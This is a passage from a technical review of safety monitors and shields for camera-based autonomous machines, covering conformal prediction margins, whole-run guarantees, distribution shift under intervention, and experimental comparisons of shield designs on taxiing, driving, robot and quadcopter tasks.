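The proof puts all the actions in order, from hard left to hard right. The actions of a car that steers and brakes at the same time can't be ordered this way. The landmark vehicle also had two controls, but its motion split into two separate problems with one control each.

Computing the safety value also takes a lot of computation. In a similar taxiing problem, Lin and colleagues used 101 grid points for each of three quantities, or about a million states. A graphics processor took at most 2 seconds to do the calculation, but six quantities would require about a trillion states. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the value, and they include the estimator's uncertainty in the calculation. However, they assume random sensor noise rather than tampering, and the network's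 approximation introduces errors.

Verification also has to finish before the system's next action. Jeary and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds per image for one small photo-sorting network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one. They warn that for large networks, exact methods take too long and faster methods give bounds too loose to be useful. GUARDIAN's taxiing images had only 128 pixels each.

### Changes larger than epsilon

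Nothing on board can measure how much an attacker has changed an image, so $\varepsilon$ is an assumption. If the change exceeds $\varepsilon$, $X$ may leave out the true state without any warning. A sticker on a sign can turn a few pixels from black to white, a change far larger than a limit of 0.021 allows. Even a slight camera movement can do the same along the edge of a white runway marking.

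*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) argues that landing systems need testing against physically plausible disturbances like these rather than abstract pixel noise. It also found that a standard method of searching for harmful geometric changes did worse than random sampling, so failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

The limit on ordinary error, $b$, is also an assumption, usually based on data. In their taxiing problem, Lin and colleagues proved the plane safe with error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors on test images. At 99.7%, they could not prove it safe without changing the controller, so the result depended on a few rare errors. An attacker may also be able to time the attack for when the network is already wrong.

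*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) avoids $b$ by working from the known shape of a target, such as a runway marking. Before deployment, the method divides the possible camera positions and angles into thousands of boxes and works out which pixels the target could light up from each box. When an image arrives, the method discards the boxes that couldn't have produced it, then uses the target's corners to narrow the rest. The resulting sets contained the true position and angle for all 100 simulated landing images and all 138 real images of a road sign.

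This method allows a limited number of pixels to change by any amount. In the real images, up to 3,072 pixels, or 1% of the total, could be wrong, but the target's edges had to remain visible. Processing each image took between 2 and 3.5 seconds on average, and a plane landing at 70 metres per second covers at least 140 metres in that time. The guarantee also depends on the target being unaltered. If someone repaints the runway marking, the calculated position can be wrong even if the camera records the marking perfectly.

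## How long does a safety guarantee last?

A monitor's sets may contain the true state 95% of the time on average, over cases like the calibration data, and still fail every time in a rare state. The 95% also applies to one image at a time. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 600 in a minute, and to keep a car safe for that minute, the monitor needs a set that contains the true state for every image.

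### From one step to a whole run

If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

Multiplying like this is correct if the misses at different steps are independent. It also gives a valid lower limit if, at every step, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true state *given everything that has happened so far*. An average of 95% doesn't guarantee this, because the images in one run share the same light and weather.

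Coverage at each step does not determine how many runs finish without a miss. Suppose two networks both have 95% coverage at each step of a 20-step run. The first fails at every step of foggy runs, which are one run in 20, and never fails otherwise, so it completes 95% of its runs without a miss. The second fails exactly once in every run, at a random step, so none of its runs are free of misses.

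The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. This *union bound* holds even when the misses are not independent. With a 1% miss rate per step, the chance of a miss in 20 steps is at most 20%, so at least 80% of runs have none. With a 5% miss rate, the sum over the same 20 steps is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing, as the second network shows.

To get 95% coverage over 20 steps this way, each step can have a miss rate of at most 0.25%. A finite conformal margin then requires at least 399 calibration errors. Covering the 600 images in a minute requires at least 11,999, and the rarest and largest of these errors determine the margin.

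Treating each run as a single case avoids this. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* scores each run by its largest error in each region of the state space. In the Mountain Car test, with seven regions and a target of 95%, the margins held for all 90 steps in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. The images had a blur that was absent from the network's training data, but the calibration runs had the same blur and the same controller, so the margins already allowed for both.

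This kind of guarantee allows a 5% chance of a miss across all 90 steps, so it doesn't weaken during the run. It ends at step 90, because the largest error in 90 steps doesn't reliably predict the largest in 900. It also applies to each run separately, so the operator of a fleet that makes 100 runs should expect about five with a miss.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies the same idea to predicting how a vehicle, possibly with a trailer, will move. Its score is the largest scaled error in any coordinate at any predicted moment. The resulting 95% guarantee holds for a whole predicted path, but not for all the plans a planner compares at once. If a planner compares 100 plans and badly wrong predictions make five of them look safer than they are, it will tend to pick one of those five, and the chance that its chosen plan is covered may be far below 95%.

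### Why a miss need not cause an accident

Suppose a monitor's set of possible distances to an obstacle runs from 70 to 80 metres, but the obstacle is really 69 metres away. If the car needs 75 metres to stop, the monitor makes it brake. If it needs 50 metres, the monitor lets it continue, which is also safe at 69. The error is dangerous only if the stopping distance is between 69 and 70 metres.

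Whole-run coverage is therefore a lower limit on the safety rate, which can be much higher. For example, Yun and Azizan's model car avoided every collision even though its margin usually failed to contain the true distance.

Misses tend to cluster. A shadow that causes one bad estimate, for example, will probably cause the next one too. For the same number of misses, clustering means that fewer runs contain any, but those runs are more dangerous. A car may get through ten misses spread over an hour but crash after ten in a row.

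### How interventions shift the data

Conformal prediction requires the calibration errors and the new errors to be exchangeable. A monitor can break this condition just by intervening. In the earlier example of a single 10-metre margin, coverage dropped from 95% to 80% when the share of far vehicles rose from 10% to 40%. A monitor that makes the car keep a larger gap could cause such a rise, even if the network and the road stayed the same.

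*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports a possible case of this. Its filters hand over to a safe controller when a learned safety value falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold should make the system safer, but the experimental results did not improve steadily as the threshold became stricter. The paper suggests that this may be because each setting had only 50 trials and because the stricter thresholds took the learned safe controller into states unlike those in its training data.

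Other people can add to the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with settings where others react to the machine, so a new controller also changes their behaviour. For instance, if a car leaves a larger gap, other drivers may cut into it more often.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. A new controller changes how often the machine visits each state but not the network's error rates in each state. Deployment can also change the error rates themselves. With a dirty lens, for example, the network may give a wrong estimate for a plane on the centreline far more often than it did in the tests, whichever controller is steering.

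The first kind of shift is why *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* leaves its main guarantee unproved. The researchers wanted to show that an action the shield allows has at least a 95% probability of being acceptable in the true state. An action is acceptable if the robot could then keep its risk of failure below the shield's limit, assuming it perceived everything correctly from the next step on.

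The first calibration images have to come from a robot with no shield, which in the paper's theory picks its actions at random. That robot reaches different positions from a robot whose shield keeps turning it back towards the centreline, so the calibration images come from a different distribution than the images the shielded robot sees. The proof would be straightforward if the two distributions were the same.

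The paper proves a guarantee for whole runs, but only for a robot with perfect perception. If every allowed action has a failure probability of at most 10%, and the robot starts safe and never gets stuck, it stays safe for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $0.9^n$. This guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, and after 20 steps it is only about 12%.

### Calibrating in rounds

As a remedy, the paper proposes the loop mentioned earlier, in which engineers calibrate, let the shielded robot drive to collect new images, and calibrate again. But each calibration changes the sets, which changes the actions the shield blocks and so the positions the robot reaches, and the loop may never settle. Suppose a warehouse robot with a margin of 20 centimetres drives close to the shelves, where reflections cause large errors. Calibration then gives a margin of 60 centimetres. With that margin the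 robot stays in the middle of the aisle, where errors are small, and the next calibration gives 20 centimetres again.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by changing the margin gradually. If $q$ is the current margin and $\hat{q}$ the one that the new data call for, the next margin is

$$(1-g)\,q + g\,\hat{q}$$

where $g$ is between 0 and 1. With $g = 0.5$, the warehouse robot moves from 20 centimetres to 40. If errors at that distance call for a margin of 40, the loop has settled, and from then on the calibration data match the robot's own driving.

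The robot still has to drive during the earlier rounds, and in the first its margin was 40 centimetres too small. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of iterative calibration establishes convergence, but not coverage after each update. Even convergence requires, roughly, that a change in one round leads to a smaller change in the next.

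In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that holds in every round. They study errors in a model of how the machine moves rather than perception errors, but the circular problem is the same. They also give an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe.

In that example, the safe set is $x \geq 0$. The engineers' model is $\dot{x} = u$, but the system follows $\dot{x} = -(1+x)u$, so it moves in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The controller used for calibration always applies the same negative $u$. This moves the system away from the edge of the safe set, so every calibration run is safe. The model's largest errors in those runs give a margin $r$.

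At the edge of the safe set, a safety filter with this margin requires $u$ to be at least $r$, because the model predicts that a positive $u$ moves the system inwards. But a positive $u$ moves it straight out of the set. The model's error there is at least $2r$, twice the margin, and the calibration runs didn't reveal it because they never included a positive $u$.

One remedy is to limit how much the error can grow from one round to the next, work out how far the largest error in a run could rise when the controller changes, and include that rise in the new margin. If calibration under the present controller gives a margin of 20 centimetres and the change could add at most 5, a margin of 25 covers the new controller too. The calibration score is the largest error in the run, so the guarantee covers the whole run.

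This may be harder for a neural network that reads images, because its error can jump between two nearby positions, as TaxiNet's did where another runway hid the markings. A limit on the rise in error would have to allow for such jumps.

*Adaptive conformal inference* corrects the sets during operation instead of between rounds. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the update rule. If $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\delta_t$ the rate that the method currently uses to build its sets, and $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, then

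$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta\,(\delta - m_t)$$

With a target of 5% and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next sets. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

The rule works under any shift, but as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes, it bounds only the long-run average miss rate. A car could have all its misses in one minute. The rule also needs to learn after each step whether the set contained the true state. A car can check a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in one second by waiting a second, but it usually can't check its estimate of where the pedestrian is now because it has no better measurement for comparison.

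### Error rates for each true state

Scarbro and Mangal avoid the first kind of shift by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. They count the labelled images that show the state and how often the network gives each possible output for those images. If the network confuses "left" with "centre" in 4% of the images taken on the left, that rate doesn't depend on how often the plane is on the left, so the controller can change without making the estimate out of date.

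This independence is only approximate when the states are coarse. A state that covers a strip of taxiway several metres wide includes easy and hard positions, so a controller that keeps the plane at the outer edge of the strip can have a different error rate from one that keeps it at the inner edge.

Counting errors on a limited number of images only estimates the error rate, so Scarbro and Mangal use *exact binomial intervals*, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. The upper end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number or more.

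Suppose the network makes no errors in 100 images of a state. The lower end is zero. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of 100 correct outputs would be $(1-r)^{100}$, so the upper end satisfies

$$(1-r)^{100} = 0.025$$

which gives $r \approx 3.6\%$. A perfect test of 100 images is therefore compatible with an error in one image out of 28. With 50 images the limit would be 7.1%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.37%.

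Simpler approximate intervals are often narrower, but they can contain the true rate less often than they should, especially when the rate is near zero. Scarbro and Mangal accept the wider intervals because their proof needs coverage that holds for any sample size.

The proof also requires all the intervals to be correct at once. The paper's model of TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, so there are 256 intervals. By the union bound, they are all correct with at least 95% probability if each has a failure chance of 5% divided by 256, or about 0.02%. With no errors in 100 images, the upper end of the interval then rises from 3.6% to 8.8%.

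The experiments used intervals at a significance level of 5%. If that level applies to each interval separately, the union bound gives no guarantee that all 256 contain their true values. The probability that they all do would still be above zero, because errors in the counts for one state are related, but the proof would not give a value for it.

Wider intervals also give some protection when deployment changes the error rates. If the real rate rises from 1% to 3%, it is still inside an interval that ends at 3.6%. But the width depends on the number of images and doesn't account for conditions such as fog or dirt. If the network makes no errors on 100 clear images but fails on 30% of foggy ones, the interval doesn't contain the error rate in fog. Collecting more clear images would narrow the interval without making it more accurate in fog.

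### A guarantee with two probabilities

Scarbro and Mangal combine these intervals with their belief envelope to get a guarantee for a run of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \geq (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the shield's threshold. The shield allows an action only if, for every belief in the envelope, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that a shield with perfect perception would also allow it. The number $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that such an action keeps the machine in the safe set, allowing for disturbances such as wind. The total chance that any interval is wrong is $\delta$.

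The proof first assumes that all the intervals are right, so the envelope contains the correct belief. If the machine has been safe so far, the next action is acceptable with probability at least $\beta$, and an acceptable action keeps the machine safe with probability at least $\gamma$. Each step therefore succeeds with probability at least $\beta\gamma$, given the history up to that point. Because these bounds are conditional on the history, they can be multiplied, so the machine stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$.

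The inner probability is about runs, and the outer one is about the data that the engineers collected. With $\delta = 5\%$, there is a 95% chance that the data give good intervals, in which case the inner bound holds for every run of the machine. If the data are misleading, the bound may fail for every run, so the 5% is the chance of misleading data and not a share of runs. If a fleet of planes uses the same intervals, either all of the planes have the guarantee or none do.

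The table compares the inner bound with 200 simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 steps at each threshold. In these models $\gamma$ is 1, so the bound is $\beta^{20}$. In each run the network's error rates were random values within the intervals.

| Threshold $\beta$ | Guaranteed safe | Runs without failure | Runs that got stuck (included in previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 12.0% |
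| 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 26.5% |

The bound is far below the observed rate in each row because it assumes the worst allowed probability at every step. It also does not reliably show which threshold works best. Raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly triples the guarantee, but the share of runs without failure was lower at 0.95. With 200 runs, that difference could be due to chance. Stuck runs count as runs without failure, although a real plane would still be rolling.

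A guarantee is *vacuous* when it is true but too weak to be useful. The table below gives the number of steps for which $(\beta\gamma)^H$ stays above one half, and the equivalent time for a machine running at ten steps a second.

| $\beta\gamma$ | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.99 | 68 | 6.8 seconds |
| 0.999 | 692 | 69 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | about 12 minutes |

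Raising $\beta$ to 0.9999 would lengthen the guarantee, but the shield could then allow only actions that are almost certain to be safe. If the network's error rate could be as high as 3.6%, a single report can seldom provide that much certainty, so the shield would probably block nearly every action. Raising $\beta$ also can't make up for a low $\gamma$. If wind has a 1% chance of pushing the machine out of the safe set at each step, the bound falls below one half within 69 steps, however good the perception is.

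The multiplication also assumes that each output depends only on the current true state, not on earlier outputs. If the network has a 10% error rate in some state, the model treats three wrong outputs in a row as a one-in-a-thousand event. But if a single shadow causes all three, the real chance is close to one in ten. The shield would treat each repeated mistake as new evidence and could assign a high probability to the wrong state. The envelope lets the error rate vary from step to step, but only within the intervals, and a shadow that makes an error almost certain takes the rate far outside them.

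### Wider margins for unfamiliar images

When deployment changes the error rates, the monitor needs a way to detect the change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to allow for differences between how a machine's surroundings behave in operation and how they behaved in its calibration data. Such methods usually need a limit on the size of the shift. Yun and Azizan wanted a method that needs neither this limit nor the true state during operation, so ATOM-CBF relies on a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

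The method calculates an error margin by multiplying the detector's uncertainty score by the largest ratio of error to score in ordinary data. It does this for distance and direction, then combines the two. For the model car, the single-network version had a ratio of 0.0369 for distance and an average score of 4.28 on ordinary data, so its usual distance margin was about 16 centimetres. Unfamiliar obstacles multiplied the average score by about 2.5, which increased the margin to about 40 centimetres.

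The version that compares five networks, whose car often got stuck, started with a similar margin of about 18 centimetres. Its scores often rose at least tenfold on unfamiliar obstacles, which widened the margin to 1.8 metres or more.

Yun and Azizan also tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. The robot's network was trained on clear, high-contrast images of a sphere. The robot then faced a cube in simulated dense fog, while its main controller tried to steer it into the cube. With an ordinary safety filter, the robot collided in 2% of trials in clear conditions and 97% in the fog. With each version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in 100 trials.

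No collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3.6% in that fog, by the same calculation as before. The robot also had no destination, so it could pass the test by standing still. The margin grew enough to prevent collisions in these trials, but the experiment doesn't show whether the robot could still do anything useful.

Unfamiliar inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration data, so the method has no formal guarantee for them. Yun and Azizan therefore use the largest ratio instead of a percentile. For the margin to hold on a new image, the detector's score must rise at least in proportion to the network's error.

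The usual measure of a detector doesn't test this. It gives the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. That chance was 95.6% for the car's single-network version and over 99% for both versions on the four-legged robot. A detector can rank inputs almost perfectly and still give scores that are too low for the size of the error. A detector can also give a low score to a familiar-looking image that the network gets badly wrong, such as the earlier image of an ordinary car on a clear afternoon, and the margin would then be far smaller than the error.

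## Do set-based monitors do better than monitors of a single estimate?

A monitor that checks the whole set can catch a danger that a monitor relying on one estimate would miss, as long as the set contains the true state, but it also intervenes more often when there is no danger. Suppose a car needs 75 metres to stop, and its network reports an obstacle at 80 metres when the true distance could be anything from 70 to 90. If this happens 1,000 times and the obstacle is nearer than 75 metres in 30 of them, relying on the report leads to 30 collisions. Checking the whole set prevents all 30, but the car also brakes 970 times when it could have continued.

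At any one moment, a set-based monitor never allows an action that a single-estimate monitor would block, provided the estimate is in the set, because an action that is safe from every state in the set is also safe from the estimated one. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, similarly concludes that when measurements are corrupted, acting on one possible state can compromise safety, while acting on the whole set only causes some unnecessary interventions.

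Over a whole run, the set-based monitor can still do worse. When a monitor blocks an action, the machine does something else, which may take it to a more dangerous position or leave it stuck. Testing this requires closed-loop experiments, in which the monitor's decisions affect what the machine does next and what its sensors record.

### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal ran the most direct comparison, on four simulated problems:

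- TaxiNet is the taxiing task described earlier, with 16 states and 16 possible perception outputs.
- In Obstacle, a robot moves around a 7-by-7 grid and has to avoid certain cells. There are 50 states but only 3 outputs.
- In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced. There are 82 states and 82 outputs.
- In Refuel, a robot on a grid has to avoid obstacles and must not run out of fuel. There are 344 states and 29 outputs, and no output shows directly whether the tank is empty.

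The error rates for TaxiNet and CartPole came from real neural networks. For the other two problems, the researchers made them up.

Two of the five shields use a single belief. One computes it from the latest output alone, and the other updates it from step to step. The remaining three are the belief envelope, a version of it that needs less computation because it samples 500 beliefs, and the shield of Carr and colleagues, which lists the possible states without their probabilities. All five supervised the same controller, a neural network that had learned each task without a shield.

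Each run ended when it failed, when the shield got stuck, or when it completed a set number of steps, which ranged from 15 to 30 across the problems. Scarbro and Mangal did 200 runs per condition and tried nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 for each shield except Carr's, which has no threshold. The table shows the results at the threshold with the fewest failures. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck.

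| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief with memory | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| List of possible states | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many lists |

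On TaxiNet and Obstacle, runs with the envelope failed about 10 percentage points less often than runs with the single belief, but got stuck more often. The envelope completed slightly more runs on TaxiNet (53% compared with 49%) but far fewer on Obstacle (14% compared with 31.5%). On CartPole the shields hardly differed, because one output nearly always identifies the state.

A low failure rate can be misleading. The shield that lists possible states failed in only 9% of TaxiNet runs, but it got stuck in all the others. Using only the latest output gave almost the same result. On both TaxiNet and Obstacle, the lists nearly always included states that required conflicting actions. On CartPole, where the lists stayed short, the same shield completed 98.5% of runs.

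The next table uses the same format, but with each shield at the threshold that gave the most completed runs.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 64 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 | 1.5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Single belief with memory | 36 / 1 | 30 / 28 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 39 / 1 | 21.5 / 46 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 |
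| List of possible states | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many lists |

The single-belief monitor completed 63% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 53% for the envelope monitor. Lowering the single-belief monitor's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 had removed nearly all its stuck runs and barely changed its failure rate.

On Refuel, the simplest shield, which used only the latest output, did best by this measure. It completed 97% of runs, while the shield using a single belief with memory completed 62%. The outputs don't show how close the robot is to a crash or an empty tank, so the shields that tracked beliefs often found no action safe enough. The comparison doesn't include the controller without a shield, so it's unclear how much the shield contributed to the 97%.

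### How firm is the envelope's advantage?

With 200 runs per condition, chance alone can move a failure rate by several points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap on TaxiNet is about 1 to 19 points, and the interval for the gap on Obstacle is about 4 to 17. The envelope probably prevents failures at these settings, but on TaxiNet the benefit could be tiny.

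Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes a shield's failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose a shield's true failure rate were 30% at all nine thresholds. With 200 runs at each, the lowest of the nine measured rates would be about 25% on average. Every shield with a threshold benefited from this choice, but shields whose results vary more benefit more.

On TaxiNet, the envelope failed far less often at a threshold of 0.90 than at 0.85 or 0.95. At 0.95 it failed in 34% of runs, about as often as the single belief, and it got stuck in 26.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the single belief. A better test would choose each shield's threshold on one batch of runs and measure its failure rate on another.

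A second test by Scarbro and Mangal supports the envelope more strongly. They searched within the measured intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures, and kept those rates fixed during each run. The envelope's failure rate on TaxiNet then fell steadily as the threshold rose, reaching 27% at 0.95, while the lowest rate for the single belief was 37.5%. The search targeted the envelope, so the test should have been hardest on the envelope. The sampled version, which had almost matched the envelope in the first test, failed in 34.5% of runs here, as one would expect if the samples miss some of the worst cases.

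But the gap almost disappeared in further tests on TaxiNet, which used intervals of different widths and the same kind of search. The lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief. At those settings, the envelope got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single belief in 0.5%.

Comparing shields at similar stuck rates also weakens the case for the envelope. On Obstacle, the envelope at a threshold of 0.80 failed in 20.5% of runs and got stuck in 48.5%, while the single belief at 0.95 failed in 16% and got stuck in 52.5%. On TaxiNet, the envelope at 0.85 failed in 43.5% and got stuck in 12%, while the single belief at 0.95 failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. The envelope failed more often in both comparisons, though the differences are within the range of chance.

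Part of the envelope's benefit may therefore come from being stricter. Raising the single belief's threshold to 0.98 or 0.99 would also make it stricter, but the study tested thresholds only up to 0.95. On Obstacle, nobody knows whether a single belief at 0.99 would match the envelope's 5.5% failure rate, or how often it would get stuck.

### Conformal sets without memory

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* compared its conformal shield with another shield on the simulated taxiing robot. The other shield used the same table of safe actions but looked up only the state that the network ranked most likely.

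The researchers calculated the probability of each outcome with a model checker instead of simulating individual runs. This avoids sampling error from simulation, but the results still depend on error rates measured on a limited number of test images. They considered runs of up to 30 steps, with controllers that chose the safest allowed action, a random one or the worst one.

The conformal sets generally made failure less likely. The robot was also more likely to complete its run with 95% sets than with the single-estimate shield, but less likely with 99% and 99.5% sets because it often got stuck. It could never get stuck with the single-estimate shield, since the table allowed at least one action in every state.

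Some of the reduction in failures comes from ending each run when the shield gets stuck, since a robot whose run ends at step 5 can't leave the taxiway at step 20.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared conformal sets with their own shields, using perception data from the same simulated robot. With 99.5% sets, the conformal shield got stuck in 85.5% of runs and failed in 12.5%, which was 25 of the 29 runs that didn't get stuck. With 95% sets, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. At the settings where each failed least, the envelope failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, and the single belief failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%.

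These figures aren't comparable with the earlier TaxiNet results, because the perception data are different. They may also be less precise than the paper's stated 200 runs per shield would suggest, because the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields are as wide as 100 runs would give.

The two studies had different results with 95% conformal sets. In the first, the robot completed more runs with them than with a single estimate. In the second, it completed 25% of runs with them and 38% with a single belief. This is probably because the single estimate in the first study came from the latest image alone, while the single belief in the second also used earlier images and the probability of each state. In this task, using earlier images and probabilities seems to have raised the completion rate more than replacing a single estimate with a set did.

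### When a robot could pass on either side

Filters that adjust a robot's movement continuously have a similar trade-off. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), filters that check the estimated state and add a margin tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows, while those that check every possible state become too cautious when it's unclear which way to steer. The second type may make a robot stop in front of a pillar that it could pass on either side.

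Their alternative uses the set for one part of the safety condition and the estimate for the other. As before, $B$ is the safety margin that the filter keeps above zero, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, $X$ is the set of possible states and $\hat{x}$ is the estimate. The rate at which $B$ changes has a part $D(x)$ that doesn't depend on the robot's action and a part $G(x)u$ that does. The filter requires

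$$\min_{x \in X}\big[D(x) + \alpha B(x)\big] + G(\hat{x})\,u \geq 0$$

The minimum makes the filter react as strongly as the most dangerous possible state requires, while the estimate sets the direction. In the example, the robot turns hard to one side.

This weakens the guarantee, because the chosen action can be unsafe if its effect at the true state is worse than at the estimate. After computing an action, the filter can check whether this difference could make the action unsafe at any state in the set. If it couldn't, the original guarantee still holds.

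Rober, Jia and How tested the method on a simple simulated vehicle and on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. It prevented collisions, while the other filters designed for uncertain estimates either allowed collisions or were too cautious. They also trained a neural network to replace the minimum, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the guarantee. With this version, a real four-legged robot got through a field of obstacles despite position errors that had made it collide under an ordinary filter.

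Accounting for uncertainty also worked better in other recent simulations, when the allowance for it changed with the situation. Paudel and Borquez compared a filter that treated the estimate as correct with one that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was. Tracking uncertainty nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with the first filter. The uncertainty-tracking filter was also less cautious than equally safe filters that added a margin for uncertainty. It uses a probability distribution rather than a strict set, and its guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to a whole run.

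*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studied robots that follow a leader by camera. The researchers compared no error margin, one fixed conformal margin, and margins that grew as the leader approached the edge of the camera's view or range. The varying margins gave markedly higher safety rates than the other two and were much smaller on average than a fixed margin set for the riskiest positions. The fixed conformal margin was also a set-based method, so not every set-based method would have done as well.

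### A simulated car

Miao and colleagues tested a simulated car in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car finished all of them safely with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather with its neural networks alone. The other 45, in various amounts of fog and rain, all ended in a collision or a lane departure.

With the correction, the car recovered in 33 of the 45 scenarios tested and failed in the other 12. The average delay was 2.8%. The corrected car also finished the 9 scenarios it had finished without the correction.

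The results depended heavily on the controller. One controller recovered 6 of its 15 scenarios, another 12 and the third all 15, although all three used the same networks and learned correction. Recovery also varied by road, with 8 of 15 scenarios recovered on the left-hand curve, 12 on the right-hand curve and 13 on the straight. The 45 scenarios share controllers, roads and weather, so they provide less evidence than 45 unrelated tests would.

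The trials show that the correction can prevent accidents, but they don't isolate the value of using a set, because the comparison car had no monitor. Many simple changes, such as subtracting a fixed 5 metres from every reported distance or driving more slowly in bad weather, might have helped a car that failed every time in fog and rain.

The learned network may also have corrected a consistent error. If fog makes the perception module overestimate distances by 10 metres, a network trained on pairs of reports and true distances can learn to subtract 10. A single corrected estimate would then provide much of the benefit. The researchers could test how much the set contributes by running the same scenarios with the average of the sampled states in place of the riskiest one.

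### A real quadcopter

An older and much smaller experiment came closer to isolating the effect of using a set. In 2023, Sun and colleagues tested their learned ellipsoids in real quadcopter landings. They counted a landing as safe only if the quadcopter switched off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide, 10 long and 5 high around the pad's position.

The quadcopter took a measurement and computed the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of that size, the quadcopter flew to its centre and landed. Otherwise it flew towards the pad until it reached the ellipsoid's surface and measured again. The team placed the pad at 10 random positions, and the quadcopter landed safely all 10 times.

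For comparison, the team kept the same landing procedure but replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one around the estimate. The quadcopter then always accepted its first measurement, and 9 of the 10 landings failed. If the two versions were equally good, a split this extreme would occur in about one in 8,000 experiments.

The sets clearly helped, partly by showing how uncertain each measurement was. The learned ellipsoid could also correct a systematic error by being off-centre, while the tiny one was always centred on the estimate. A quadcopter that always took a second measurement from closer up would have been harder to beat.

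The task also suited a set-based monitor unusually well. When the ellipsoid was large, the quadcopter just moved to another position and took another measurement, which added a little time. The new measurement wasn't guaranteed to be better, but in these runs it was usually good enough for a precise landing.

### Which monitor suits which machine?

The choice of monitor matters least when the perception output nearly identifies the true state. On CartPole, even the strict list of possible states worked well, and the single belief took far less computation than the envelope would have.

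More informative observations can also help any monitor that must tell safe situations from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compared three filters, each using a different internal description of the scene. When all three were set to let through about 2% of hazards, the filter whose description least often made safe and hazardous situations look alike refused about half as many safe actions as the others. For a robot with only 3 outputs for 50 states, a second sensor might therefore help more than a more careful shield.

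When observations are ambiguous, the choice depends on how bad it is to get stuck. Let $c$ be the cost of a stuck run as a fraction of the cost of a failure. In 100 TaxiNet runs, the envelope at 0.90 has a cost of $25.5 + 21.5c$, and the single belief at 0.90 has a cost of $36 + c$. The envelope is better if

$$25.5 + 21.5c < 36 + c$$

which means that $c$ must be below about 0.51. Applying the same calculation to the later TaxiNet tests, where the failure rates were 27% and 29.5%, gives a limit of only 0.13. The answer therefore depends heavily on a difference in failure rates that the experiments haven't measured precisely.

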